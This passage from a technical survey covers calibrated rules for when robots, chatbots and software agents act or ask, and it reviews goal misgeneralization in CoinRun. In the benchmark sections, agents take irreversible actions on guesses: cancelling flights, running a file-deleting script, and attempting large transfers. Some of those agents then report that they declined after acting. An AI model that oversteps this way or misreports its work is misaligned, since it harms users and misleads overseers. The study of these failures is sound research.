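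With GPT-3.5, the error rates came close to their limits. KnowNo's sets missed the right option for 34 of the 200 kitchen instructions, and in 30 of those cases the set contained only one option.

Introspective planning lowered the over-step rate in every pair, but on the hazard test it didn't lower the number of wrong actions. Out of 200 instructions, KnowNo acted alone on 45 and got about 16 wrong, while introspective planning acted alone on 74 and also got 16 wrong. The over-step rate fell because correct unaided actions doubled from about 29 to 58. This saves the owner many questions, and the over-ask rate fell from 51.3% to 6.4%.

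Liang and colleagues also tried introspective planning without the conformal step. The model reasoned about the instruction and listed the options it considered valid. This version had a success rate of 96.5% and an over-step rate of 3.8%, and it never asked about an unambiguous instruction. It did better than the calibrated version on all three measures, but it has no conformal guarantee.

One likely reason is that the letter probabilities must add up to 1, as though exactly one option were right. If a Coke and a Pepsi both fit the instruction, they must share the probability, and the model may put nearly all of it on one. When the model lists valid options in words, it can include both. Liang and colleagues tried calibrating on whole lists of valid options instead of single ones, but the resulting sets were too cautious to be useful.

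A developer could get a different guarantee for the uncalibrated planner from the binomial calculation that Geifman and El-Yaniv use, which works for any fixed rule tested on fresh cases. The planner acted alone on 65 instructions, and if it got 3 of them wrong, its selective risk is below about 11.5% with 95% confidence. That limit holds only for instructions from the same source and if nobody adjusted the planner after seeing the results. Still, it is lower than the observed error rate of every conformal planner in the table.

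The published rates are not fully consistent. The uncalibrated version asked about 135 of the 200 instructions and never about an unambiguous one, so at most 65 can have been unambiguous. But another method in the same test had an over-ask rate of 1.3%, which requires at least 75 unambiguous instructions. The large differences are probably real, but the small ones shouldn't be given much weight. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo are also old models, and a current model would probably have fewer misses.

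### Changes in the mix of instructions

The appendices of *Introspective Planning* include three tests of distribution shift, with the cutoff still calibrated on the original kitchen instructions. The test sets contained 200 unambiguous instructions, 200 ambiguous ones, and 100 instructions with new objects and scenes. The target was again 85%.

| Test set | KnowNo, GPT-3.5: success | KnowNo, GPT-3.5: asked | KnowNo, GPT-4 Turbo: success | KnowNo, GPT-4 Turbo: asked |
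|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 83.0% | 74.5% | 83.0% | 72.0% |
| Unambiguous only | 90.5% | 67.0% | 95.0% | 36.5% |
| Ambiguous only | 84.5% | 86.5% | 93.5% | 85.5% |
| New objects and scenes | 80.0% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 61.0% |

Success rates fell at most 5 points below the target, and with 100 instructions a gap that size could easily be due to chance. The uncalibrated version of introspective planning again did better, with success rates between 88% and 98.5% across both models. These results are reassuring compared with the collapse of the supply-chain classifiers.

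These results are weaker evidence than they look. The success rate on the original mix of ambiguous and unambiguous instructions should fall between the rates on the two separate test sets, but it was lower than both, so the separate sets must have been easier in some other way. One comparison method also has identical figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo in all three tests, so at least one set of its figures is probably a copying error.

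None of the three test sets seems to contain concept shift in the sense used earlier, although Liang and colleagues describe the tests as covering both covariate shift and concept shift. Changing the share of ambiguous instructions or adding new objects mostly changes the inputs. Concept shift would require the same instruction in the same scene to mean something new, as in the home with the broken dishwasher.

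The appendices also give no over-step rates for these tests and leave out the conformal version of introspective planning. For the new objects and scenes, GPT-4 Turbo acted alone on 39% of instructions and missed on 15%, so up to 38% of the actions it took alone could have been wrong.

### Planners that came later

KnowNo and introspective planning both use language models without retraining them. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) retrained a small model, Gemma3-1B, to produce more one-label sets. Their robot operates in a grid of squares, and the label at each step is one of six moves, such as turning left or picking something up. Training adds a penalty when the set contains the right move and the strongest wrong move also passes the cutoff. A set that lacks the right move gets no penalty for its size, because the model should first learn the right move.

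With a 95% target, the robot asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary retraining. With an 85% target, it finished 92.2% of missions without asking for help, up from 76.3%, and 97% of all missions succeeded. At most about 3% of the unaided missions failed (3% divided by 92.2%). The one-label rule worked well here, but it needed a model that was rarely wrong.

The 97% success rate is far above the 85% target, probably because several routes lead to the same place, so a mission can succeed even when the robot strays from the labelled route. The gap suggests that mistakes cause fewer failures in the grid than they would in a kitchen. The instructions are also explicit, such as "pick up the yellow ball", so the robot never has to guess which ball the person meant.

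Wang and colleagues also tested the retrained model on 80 missions in a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, none of which had appeared in training or calibration. With the old cutoff and a 95% target, 98.1% of missions succeeded, and the robot asked at 6% of steps. The smaller grid probably made the missions shorter, which may have made up for the unfamiliar objects.

Earlier papers by Jun Wang, Yiannis Kantaros and their co-authors, cited in *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), use conformal prediction for teams of robots and for missions written in temporal logic. Temporal logic is a formal language for the order of events, such as "visit the kitchen, then the office, and never enter the corridor". A program can check a plan against such a mission exactly. *SCP-NL2TL* is about translating ordinary instructions into temporal logic. A translation mistake would be hard to catch later,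 because the robot could carry out the wrong mission without error.

Other researchers use the set for purposes besides deciding when to ask a person a question. In *CommCP* (2026), several robots exchange messages about what they are looking for, and the conformal cutoff removes objects that the language model isn't confident are relevant. In *CovNav* (2026), a robot searching for an object uses conformal prediction to decide whether to take the language model's quick answer or let it reason for longer. Longer reasoning takes some computing time but doesn't interrupt anyone. It can replace only some questions, because it can't reveal which of two bowls a person had in mind.

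*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the gap between choosing a plan and carrying it out. The robot's control program proposes several sequences of movements. One model predicts the outcome of each, and another describes the predicted outcomes in words, for example that a block goes into the back right hole. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, then chooses among the descriptions and an extra option, "none of the above". If the conformal set holds one sequence, the robot carries it out, and if it holds several, the robot asks what the person meant. If it holds only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over and show it how, and the control program learns from the demonstration.

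Yuan and colleagues also calibrate on the acceptable option with the lowest confidence, rather than the highest as KnowNo does, so the set should contain every acceptable option. Suppose someone says "bring me a soda" and both Coke and Sprite fit. KnowNo can return only the Coke and act, since either would count as right. With Yuan and colleagues' score, the set should contain both, and the robot asks. This leads to larger sets and more questions, but it protects a person who had a preference and didn't mention it. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement over uncalibrated methods in ambiguous scenarios.

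*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) goes further by calibrating on whole attempts at a task. Its robots use a neural network that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements, without choosing from a list of options. The developers run complete tasks and set the threshold at which the robot calls for an expert based on whether the tasks succeed. Dropping a bowl therefore counts as a failure, as does choosing the wrong one. But tasks completed with the expert's help count as successes, so the threshold doesn't by itself limit how often the robot fails alone.

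### The person who answers

All of KnowNo's guarantees hold only if the person gives the right answer whenever the set contains it. Ren and colleagues assumed this in their experiments and listed human error as a problem for future work.

The assumption matters a lot because most of the successes depend on the person's answers. On the 200 hazard instructions, KnowNo's sets contained the right option 169 times. It would have acted correctly without asking on about 29 of those, and the other 140 depended on an answer. If people answered 90% of those questions correctly, the success rate would fall from 84.5% to 77.5%. Wrong answers affect longer tasks more, since a person who is right 95% of the time gets two questions in a row right only about 90% of the time.

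Experiments in which people label things with the help of prediction sets provide some indirect evidence. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial. Participants named objects photographed from awkward angles, judged the emotion in Reddit comments, or decided what kind of thing a name referred to. Some worked without help, some saw the model's top three labels, and others saw conformal sets with the same coverage as the top three. The conformal sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 labels, and their size varied with the model's uncertainty.

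In all three tasks, people given conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people given the top three labels, though they weren't always faster than people without help. Showing a shorter list when the model is confident and a longer one when it isn't seems to help people choose. Robot designers can take this as support for asking about two bowls instead of listing everything on the counter.

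But those participants were identifying labels that somebody else had assigned, whereas a robot's owner has to report their own wish, which should usually be easier. However, Cresswell and colleagues gave their participants 20 practice examples, paid them more for accuracy and showed them the correct answer after every choice. Someone who is cooking dinner when a robot asks its fifth question of the evening gets none of this, and may well stop reading the options.

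How people use the set also affects what happens when the right option is missing. Hullman and colleagues describe an image-labelling study by Zhang and co-authors in which some participants formed their own judgment first, then checked whether the set contained it. Others used the set to narrow down the labels they considered. Someone who already wants the plastic bowl will notice that it wasn't offered and stop the robot, as KnowNo's designers expect. Someone who picks from whatever the robot offers may approve the wrong bowl, which could start a fire. Both cases count as failures under the guarantee.

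KnowNo's questions also often included options that were unsafe or went against the instruction, so a person who overlooked a hazard could have chosen an unsafe action. On the hazard test with GPT-4 Turbo, 51% of its sets included an option that went against the instruction. In a separate test with only safety-critical instructions, 64% of its sets included an unsafe option, compared with 6% for the uncalibrated version of introspective planning.

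## Tests on dialogue systems and software agents

A chatbot can ask questions more easily than a kitchen robot, because the person is already typing and can answer in a few seconds. Software agents, which are language models that operate programs on someone's behalf, usually can't get an answer that quickly, because people hand them a task in order to do something else. A wrong step can also cancel a flight or delete a folder. Researchers have applied conformal rules to customer messages and to panels of debating language models, and in both cases the guarantee covers the prediction sets. Most tests of software agents offer no guarantee and measure how often agents go ahead when they shouldn't.

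### A reply, a question or a human operator

*Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024) applies a conformal rule to the first step of a customer-service conversation. A classifier scores the customer's message against a fixed list of intents, such as "card not working" or "cancel transfer", and a calibrated cutoff turns the scores into a prediction set. If the set holds one intent, the chatbot proceeds with it. If it holds two to seven, a language model turns them into a clarifying question. If it holds more than seven, the chatbot asks the customer to rephrase or passes the conversation to a human operator. The limit of seven comes from research on how many items people can keep in mind at once.

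The tests of the rule covered seven collections of messages. The table compares two of them, a set of requests for airline travel information with 26 possible intents and a set of about 20,000 Dutch messages from a bank with 61.

| | Airline requests | Bank messages |
|---|---|---|
| Target coverage | 99% | 90% |
| Set coverage, messages not rejected | 99% | 91% |
| One-label sets, messages not rejected | 98% | 25% |
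| Average options in a question | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Rejected as too ambiguous | almost none | 11% |

Out of 1,000 messages to the bank, the chatbot would reject 110, act on about 220 and ask about the other 670. The airline chatbot would hardly ever ask. Most of the difference comes from the classifier. A comparison rule that returned a single intent for every message was right for 98% of airline requests and 70% of bank messages.

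As before, dividing the miss rate by the share of one-label sets gives an upper bound on the error rate when the chatbot acts. The bound is about 1% for the airline requests and 36% for the bank messages. The true rate for the bank could be much lower, and a customer who gets the wrong reply can usually retype the message. But a chatbot that blocked a card based on a one-label set would need a bound below 36%.

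A higher target lowers the limit on wrong actions, but the chatbot handles fewer messages alone. On a collection of home-assistant requests with 64 intents, a 90% target gave one-label sets for 97% of messages and almost no rejections. With a 99% target, the system rejected 28% of messages and gave one-label sets for a quarter of the rest. The limit on wrong actions fell from about 10% to 4%, and the share of messages handled alone fell from 97% to 18%.

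A low coverage target can produce empty prediction sets. On one collection with a 90% target, 90% of the sets held one intent, and the system rejected nothing and asked no questions, so the other 10% must have been empty. The published rule has no step for an empty set, and a programmer who followed it literally would prompt the language model to write a question with no options in it.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the wording of the question. Den Hengst and colleagues print a sample of the chatbot's questions and say they didn't examine the questions' quality thoroughly. In one example, a bank customer asks, "Is my card denied anywhere?" The recorded intent is card acceptance, so the customer presumably wants to know where the card works. The prediction set contains only "card not working" and "declined card payment", and the chatbot asks which of the two happened. Neither answer is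 right, because nothing has happened to this customer's card.

In another case, the whole message is "what is the matter?" and the prediction set holds 38 intents, so the chatbot rejects it. The recorded intent is a direct debit that the customer didn't recognise, which nobody could have inferred from the message. A better classifier therefore wouldn't help, and rejecting the message is the right response.

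### Requests that fit no label

Some customers ask for things that aren't on the chatbot's list of intents. The prediction set then can't contain the right label, and the coverage guarantee doesn't apply. KnowNo includes "an option not listed here" for such cases. The chatbot can rely only on the size of the set, so den Hengst and colleagues tested whether sets with more than seven intents indicate out-of-scope requests.

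One test used a collection with 150 intents and 1,000 extra messages that fit none of them, all held out of the classifier's training. It scored the rule by F1, which combines the share of rejected messages that really are out of scope with the share of out-of-scope messages that the rule rejects. A perfect rule scores 1. With the ordinary settings, a 99% target and a limit of seven, the score was 0.07. Because the rule rejects almost no ordinary messages at these settings, that score probably means it caught only about 4% of the out-of-scope ones. Customers who sent the rest would have received a reply to a request they hadn't made, or a question without the right option.

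They then chose the target and the limit again, this time to maximize F1 on a calibration set that included out-of-scope messages. The target rose to 99.5%, the limit fell to six, and F1 on new messages rose to 0.91. In a second test, which mixed airline requests into messages for a bank, tuning raised F1 from 0.76 to 0.90.

The large effect of such small changes is a little alarming. The scores already separated the two kinds of message fairly well before the tuning, ranking an out-of-scope message above an ordinary one 88% of the time in the first test, so the cutoff was most of the problem. But a developer needs examples of out-of-scope requests to find the right cutoff, and in these tests the examples came from the same source as the messages used for scoring. If a bank tunes its chatbot on airline requests, for example, success at rejecting airline requests is weak evidence that it would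 reject a kind of request nobody has thought of. Ordinary customers would also have to answer more questions with more options under the tuned settings.

A prediction set can omit the right intent even when the request is in scope. Google's commercial service Dialogflow scores only the five most likely intents. When den Hengst and colleagues set a 99% coverage target for it, every set contained all five and the chatbot rejected every message. The right intent was still among the five only 97% of the time, so a conformal method could have reached 99% only by returning intents that Dialogflow had not scored.

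### Agreement among several language models

A system can also ask several models the question and act only if they agree, much as the version-space rule requires hypotheses to agree. However, the models may influence each other.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, measured how often a panel of three language models agrees on a wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answered ten-option exam questions in eight subjects. In each of three further rounds, each model saw a summary of the others' answers and reasoning and could change its own. The models disagreed at first on 1,963 test questions, and on 469 of these they ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. Including the questions on which they agreed from the start, the panel finished with 586 unanimous wrong answers and 3,434 unanimous right ones, so a system that acted on every unanimous answer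 would be wrong about 15% of the time.

Their conformal rule averages the probabilities that the three models assign to each option, then applies a cutoff calibrated on half of the questions to turn the averages into a prediction set. The system acts if the set holds one option and otherwise passes the question to a person. The models unanimously chose a wrong option on 586 test questions, and with a 95% target, the final sets held more than one option for 480 of these (82%). The set held a single wrong option that the models had not unanimously chosen in only 2 of the 4,158 test questions.

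Wang and colleagues compare these 480 and 2 as a ratio of 240 to 1. That ratio leaves out the rule's main drawback, which is that it also sent 1,095 of the 3,434 correct unanimous answers to a person, more than two for each error it stopped. The last column of the table gives the errors that remain among unanimous answers, assuming no sets were empty.

| Subject | Unanimous errors stopped | Right answers sent to a person | Wrong among the rest |
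|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 of 35 | 4 of 631 | 31 of 658 (5%) |
| Engineering | 73 of 83 | 154 of 375 | 10 of 231 (4%) |
| Law | 158 of 162 | 330 of 344 | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| All eight subjects | 480 of 586 | 1,095 of 3,434 | 106 of 2,445 (4%) |

The rule cut the error rate on unanimous answers from 15% to about 4%. It did almost nothing in mathematics, where the models were already right about 95% of the time when they agreed, so one-label sets for nearly every question met the 95% target. In law it handed almost every question to a person, and 4 of the 18 answers it kept were wrong. The sets also gave that person little help, because they held 6.9 of the ten options on average.

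A plain threshold did about as well as the conformal rule. If the system acted only when the average probability of the top option reached 95%, it would stop 79% of the unanimous errors and send 27% of the right answers to a person, compared with 82% and 32% for the conformal rule. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the conformal rule adds the coverage guarantee and a list of plausible options for the reviewer.

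Even that guarantee holds only if the developer decides in advance which round to use. Stopping at the first round that gives a one-label set would save time, but it gives each question several chances to produce a wrong set. In the experiments, 90% to 97% of the answers given before the last round were right, depending on the subject, but no proof guarantees these rates. Khosravi and Huo's running check does limit errors among released answers, but it needs a verifier for every answer.

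A debate can help with exam questions, but it would give the models no new information about which bowl a person meant.

### Tasks that an agent should not finish

Software agents face a further difficulty because they may discover a reason to stop only partway through a task. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice such reasons, using 263 pairs of tasks set in 42 simulated environments. The agents can look up information and also take actions such as sending an email or making a bank transfer. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should carry out the first but refuse or ask for clarification in the second.

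An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that chooses at random without reading the task can expect at most 25%. The table gives the scores, in percent, for the best three of the 17 models tested and for the best OpenAI model. In the first five scenarios, the agent can identify the problem from the instruction or the list of tools, but in the last three it has to discover the problem while doing the task.

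| Reason to stop | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | 69.4 | 55.3 | 57.9 | 60.5 |
| Ambiguous action | 33.3 | 50.0 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| Conflicting constraints | 63.5 | 68.6 | 40.6 | 40.6 |
| High stakes | 53.3 | 48.1 | 48.8 | 43.3 |
| No suitable tool | 96.7 | 80.0 | 86.1 | 75.4 |
| Tool failure | 49.2 | 66.3 | 63.7 | 76.1 |
| Conflicting evidence | 36.7 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 30.0 |
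| Risk found on the way | 74.2 | 66.7 | 66.9 | 60.7 |
| Average | 59.5 | 59.4 | 53.4 | 52.5 |

The second row is the closest to the case of the two bowls, and its results are among the worst. No model got more than 53.3% of the pairs with an ambiguous action right. The agents did much better when a tool was missing, perhaps because a missing tool is hard to overlook.

Averaged over all 17 models, agents passed 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those where they should stop. Models that did well on one kind of task did not necessarily do well on the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost the same average score, but Gemini passed 90.5% of the tasks it should carry out and 65.4% of those where it should stop, while Opus passed 76.5% and 79.0%. Opus is therefore the better choice for a user who minds wrong actions more than needless questions.

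Some agents acted first and stopped afterwards. In one task, the user wants to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction, which would leave the user without a flight. In 2.6% of the runs that should have ended in a refusal, the agent took the action or delivered what the user had asked for, then reported that it had declined. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

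In the three scenarios where the problem appears during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the evidence needed to stop. A better description of the situation wouldn't have helped in those cases.

These scores describe agents running without a calibrated rule, so they carry no guarantee. They also aren't error rates in use, because half of the tasks were ones where an agent should stop, surely a far larger share than in ordinary work. The agents went ahead in about 22% of those tasks. At that rate, if 1 request in 20 were of this kind, an agent would wrongly go ahead on about 11 requests in 1,000. If 1 in 5 were, the number would be about 45. A developer would have to know this share to estimate the error rate in use, and the share can change.

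The results also have smaller weaknesses. Language models wrote the tasks, one of them graded the agents' replies, and each agent attempted each task only once. Three people checked 100 of the pairs and rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed. That is good enough to trust a gap of 20 points, but not to rank the results tied at the top.

### Agents that fill in the missing details

Agents given an ambiguous instruction often pick one reading instead of asking what the user meant. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) studied agents that operate a whole desktop computer through the mouse and keyboard. They call the problem blind goal-directedness, meaning that the agent keeps pursuing a goal whether or not the goal is safe, feasible or clear. Their benchmark has 90 tasks, 30 of which are ambiguous or leave something out.

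In one task, the user asks the agent to run a script in the current folder, saying it will tidy up the files. The folder contains two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name without opening it, and the script deleted every file. In other tasks, agents made up email addresses or transfer amounts.

Across nine models, the agents set out to act on a guess of this kind in 74.0% of the ambiguous tasks and completed the action in 42.6%. Claude Opus 4 set out to do so least often, in 56.7% of the tasks. The two smallest models completed the undesired action in only 16.6% and 20.0% of the tasks, but Shayegani and colleagues attribute this to lack of skill, since both set out to do it in 76.6%.

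Instructions to be careful helped, but not enough. Telling the agent to stop and reflect before each step lowered the rate over all 90 tasks from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. Some agents described the risk correctly and went ahead anyway. One wrote that a command would make the user's private files readable by everyone, recommended a safer command, and then ran the unsafe one.

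This is a good argument for having a separate program decide when to ask, as KnowNo and the conformal chatbot do. If the program finds two options, the model can't run the command. For an agent on a desktop computer, however, somebody would have to list the plausible next steps at every click, and two scripts with sensible names might never be listed as separate options.

The percentages probably overstate the problem, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced the behaviour. The test also has no matching tasks that the agent ought to finish, so an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. Some of the improvement from the careful prompts may come from unwarranted refusals. *AgentAbstain* avoids this with its paired tasks, and the newer models tested on it still often failed on ambiguous actions.

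### Handing uncertain steps to a stronger model

Some developers apply a confidence threshold to each step of a task, as a selective classifier would, and pass the rejected steps to a more capable model instead of a person. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tests this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. A small model proposes each action. If the average probability of the words in the proposal is below the threshold, a large model chooses the action instead.

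With Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one, the agent finished 80.8% of 400 tasks, compared with 68.3% for the small model alone and 78.3% for the large model alone. The large model handled about 15% of the steps. With another large model, Qwen3-480B, the combination finished 79.0% of tasks for $15.39, while the large model alone finished 79.3% for $52.44.

Most of the gain came from having the large model take over occasionally, rather than from using the confidence score to choose when. When the program handed over steps at random, with the same average number of calls planned, the first pair of models still finished 77.0% of tasks. The score was also a weak guide to mistakes. On 2,411 steps that another model had marked as right or wrong, a wrong step had a worse score than a right one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

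Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold so that the agent would call the large model about five times per task, which controls the number of calls but does not limit errors. A developer who wanted to limit errors would need labelled steps and a method like Geifman and El-Yaniv's for testing the threshold. Even then, once the large model has taken a step, the small model gets inputs that didn't occur in calibration, so its later scores come from a different distribution. This shift had little effect on the number of calls in these experiments.

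Most of the calls on ALFWorld came late in a task. Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute this to the small model becoming less certain the longer it continues with a wrong approach. If so, the low score often comes after the mistake. That may be acceptable when the robot can undo the mistake, such as walking into the wrong room, but it doesn't help when the robot can't, such as after throwing away the leftovers.

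### Confidence over a long task

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* collects methods for this problem and tests four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. Each agent reported its confidence at points during the tasks. These reports did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

In the experiment, overconfidence late in the task became visible only when the results were split by stage. For example, an agent might always state 70% confidence but succeed 80% of the time when it makes the estimate at step 5 and 60% of the time when it makes it at step 40. If the two sets of estimates were pooled in equal numbers, its stated confidence would look perfectly accurate.

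Combining an agent's confidence in separate steps into one estimate for the whole task is also difficult. If an agent is 95% sure of each of ten steps, multiplying gives about a 60% chance that all ten are right. That estimate is too low if mistakes tend to occur in the same tasks, and too high if the agent is overconfident at each step. These two errors may not cancel. In the survey's experiments, overconfidence had the larger effect in short chains of questions, while the clustering of mistakes became substantial in long ALFWorld tasks.

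The survey is more favorable to methods that use evidence from outside the model. An agent that writes code can run the program against tests instead of relying on its own estimate. When an instruction is ambiguous, the evidence has to come from the person. One method in the survey picks the question whose answer is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the person's intent, and asks it only if the gain is worth the interruption. For example, if the person is equally likely to mean the plastic or the metal bowl, asking "Which bowl?" resolves that uncertainty. Asking "Do you want it now?" would add no information if the person always wants it now.

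Unlike the agreement region, that formula also counts information about intent that makes no difference to the next action.

The survey also questions the use of a threshold on the chance of failure. Such a threshold treats two tasks alike if they are equally likely to fail, but asking is worth much more before an agent cancels a flight, when a question could still prevent the harm, than afterwards. The survey points to work that estimates the benefit of stepping in instead of the risk, and notes that nobody has established how the two are related over the course of a task. A threshold is reasonable for a chatbot that handles one message at a time, because the benefit of asking usually rises with the chance of a mistake. For an agent in the middle of a long task, a rule calibrated on risk alone may ask too late.

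## Experiments with learned goals and what carries over from labels

The robots, chatbots and software agents in the last two sections received their goals as instructions. Other agents learn a goal in training from a reward, a number the training program gives them when they do what the developer wants. Nobody lists the candidate goals for such an agent, and several goals may lead to exactly the same reward until the setting changes.

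### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks on randomly generated levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places in new levels, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting and uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

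It is hard to say exactly which wrong goal the agents had learned. Langosco and colleagues replaced the end wall with one that the agent could pass through, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept running. That suggests its goal was to go right rather than to reach the wall. But the part of the network that estimates how promising a situation is gave its highest values beside the wall, and the coin had no noticeable effect on those values.

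More varied training levels can prevent the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. In a repeat of the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), training with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins everywhere.

The required share depends on the task. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested three maze games and found that ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to separate the right goal from the wrong one in two of them, and about 1% in the third. They also prove that a small share can fail. If the best possible score is 1 per level and training only guarantees an average score within 0.02 of the best, an agent that ignores the coin can meet that standard when no more than 2%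 of levels have moved coins, because it loses at most 0.02 on average.

### Keeping two candidate goals

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), at the company Aligned AI, tested an agent that kept more than one interpretation of its reward. They first trained it as usual in *CoinRun*, with the coin always on the right. The agent then explored 50 levels with moved coins for 50 time steps each, without receiving rewards. A proprietary algorithm compared images from these levels with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and proposed two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

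One version of the agent pursued the average of the two rewards. Another version could show a person two images, one typical of each reward, and the person picked the correct one, which gave the agent one bit of information. This version then trained on the chosen reward for another 100,000 time steps, on levels where the coin had been moved. The table gives the share of 50,000 new levels in which each agent got the coin.

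| Agent | Got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right and jumps at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Pursues both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Pursues the coin after one answer | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent mostly collected coins by accident, since an agent that only moves right gets more than half of them. Keeping both candidates clearly helped, but Armstrong and colleagues report one score per agent, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Some of the last agent's gain may also come from its extra practice on the new kind of level. It still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and without a score for an agent trained on moved coins with the true reward, it is hard to tell how many of those it could have collected.

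They say their method uses no new reward information in the new levels. That is true of the agent that pursued both rewards, but the best score depended on the person's answer, which is reward information.

Pursuing both rewards works in this game because the goals are compatible. An agent can run to the end and come back for the coin, just as boiling water was useful for both tea and coffee. But heating both bowls doesn't help a kitchen robot that can't tell which one a person means.

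### Calibrating on 400 levels

Suppose a developer wants a conformal guarantee for the agent's goal and collects 400 calibration levels, the number of cases Ren and colleagues used for their kitchen robot. The coin is at the right-hand end of every level. On each level, a goal predictor gives "go right" a confidence between 0.90 and 0.99 and gives the rest to "get the coin". A person watches what the agent would do under each label and marks whether it is what they wanted.

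Both labels count as acceptable on every level because they lead to the same behaviour. A developer who calibrates on the acceptable label with the highest confidence, as Ren and colleagues do, will always calibrate on "go right". With a 90% coverage target and confidences spread evenly over the range, the confidence cutoff is about 0.91. About 90% of the prediction sets then contain only "go right", and the rest are empty.

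The developer now has 400 successes and no sign of a problem, and another 400,000 levels of the same kind would give the same result. When the coin moves, a predictor that ignores coins gives the same scores as before, so the agent asks on the same 10% of levels and confidently runs to the right on the others. Its over-step rate, the share of its unaided choices that are wrong, rises from zero to 100%. A developer who checks only whether the agent got the coin may still see a success more than half the time, because the agent can pick up the coin by accident while running to the right.

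A few moved coins in the calibration set wouldn't change this. With 400 levels and a 90% target, up to 39 scores can lie above the cutoff. If the person marked "go right" as wrong on 39 levels with moved coins, the cutoff would fall only to about 0.90, and every set would contain only "go right", with the 39 misses falling within the permitted 10%.

The version-space rule instead keeps both "go right" and "get the coin" as candidates, because both fit all 400 original levels. The agent acts alone while the coin is on the right. When the coin moves, the two goals lead to different routes, so the agent asks. One correct answer eliminates "go right" for every future level. If each calibration level had a 2% chance of having a moved coin, the chance that a set of 400 contained none would be about 0.03%, so the developer would almost certainly have eliminated "go right" before the agent was used.

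Conformal sets can come close to this if the developer changes what counts as the correct label. If the person writes down the goal itself, "get the coin", instead of approving behaviour, the correct label has a confidence of only 0.01 to 0.10. The cutoff then falls to about 0.02, and about 90% of the sets contain both labels. Calibrating on the acceptable label with the lowest confidence, as Yuan and colleagues do, gives the same cutoff. An agent that acts only when the set has one label would then ask on nearly every level, which is tedious but shows the developer that something is wrong. An agent that acts whenever all the labels in the set lead to the same behaviour would ask mainly when the coin had moved. It would still run past the coin on the 10% or so of levels where only "go right" passed the cutoff.

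All of this requires somebody to have put "get the coin" on the list.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment close to this thought experiment in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They let a CoinRun agent hand single steps to an expert, another agent trained on levels with moved coins. The first agent asked for help when its confidence in its next action fell below a threshold. They set the threshold from its confidence on ordinary levels, for example at the 20th percentile.

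On 1,000 levels with moved coins, the agent asked for help at almost exactly the rate the threshold implied, about 20% of steps in this example, so the number of questions could not be used to detect that the coin had moved. Help improved the agent's score, but the agent rarely asked when it came to the coin and mostly asked when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

Asking the expert for help at random times worked significantly better than asking when the agent's confidence was low. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking brought in the expert earlier, before the agent could miss the coin. They also tried a program that detects unusual images. It did about as well as random asking, and the timing of its requests was unrelated to when the coin appeared.

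The reason seems to be that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin. Trinh and colleagues trained two helper programs directly on the new levels to decide when to call the expert. One received the game's images, and it called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other received only the agent's internal representation, and it called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges. This second helper still improved the agent's performance a lot, because many of the coins were on ledges. But a threshold on the agent's confidence can't respond to information its network has discarded.

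### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Inverse reward design infers, from the reward a designer has written down, which other rewards the designer might have meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that crosses a map to reach a target. Its designer prefers dirt paths to grass and writes a reward to match, but never thinks of lava, because the maps she has in mind contain none.

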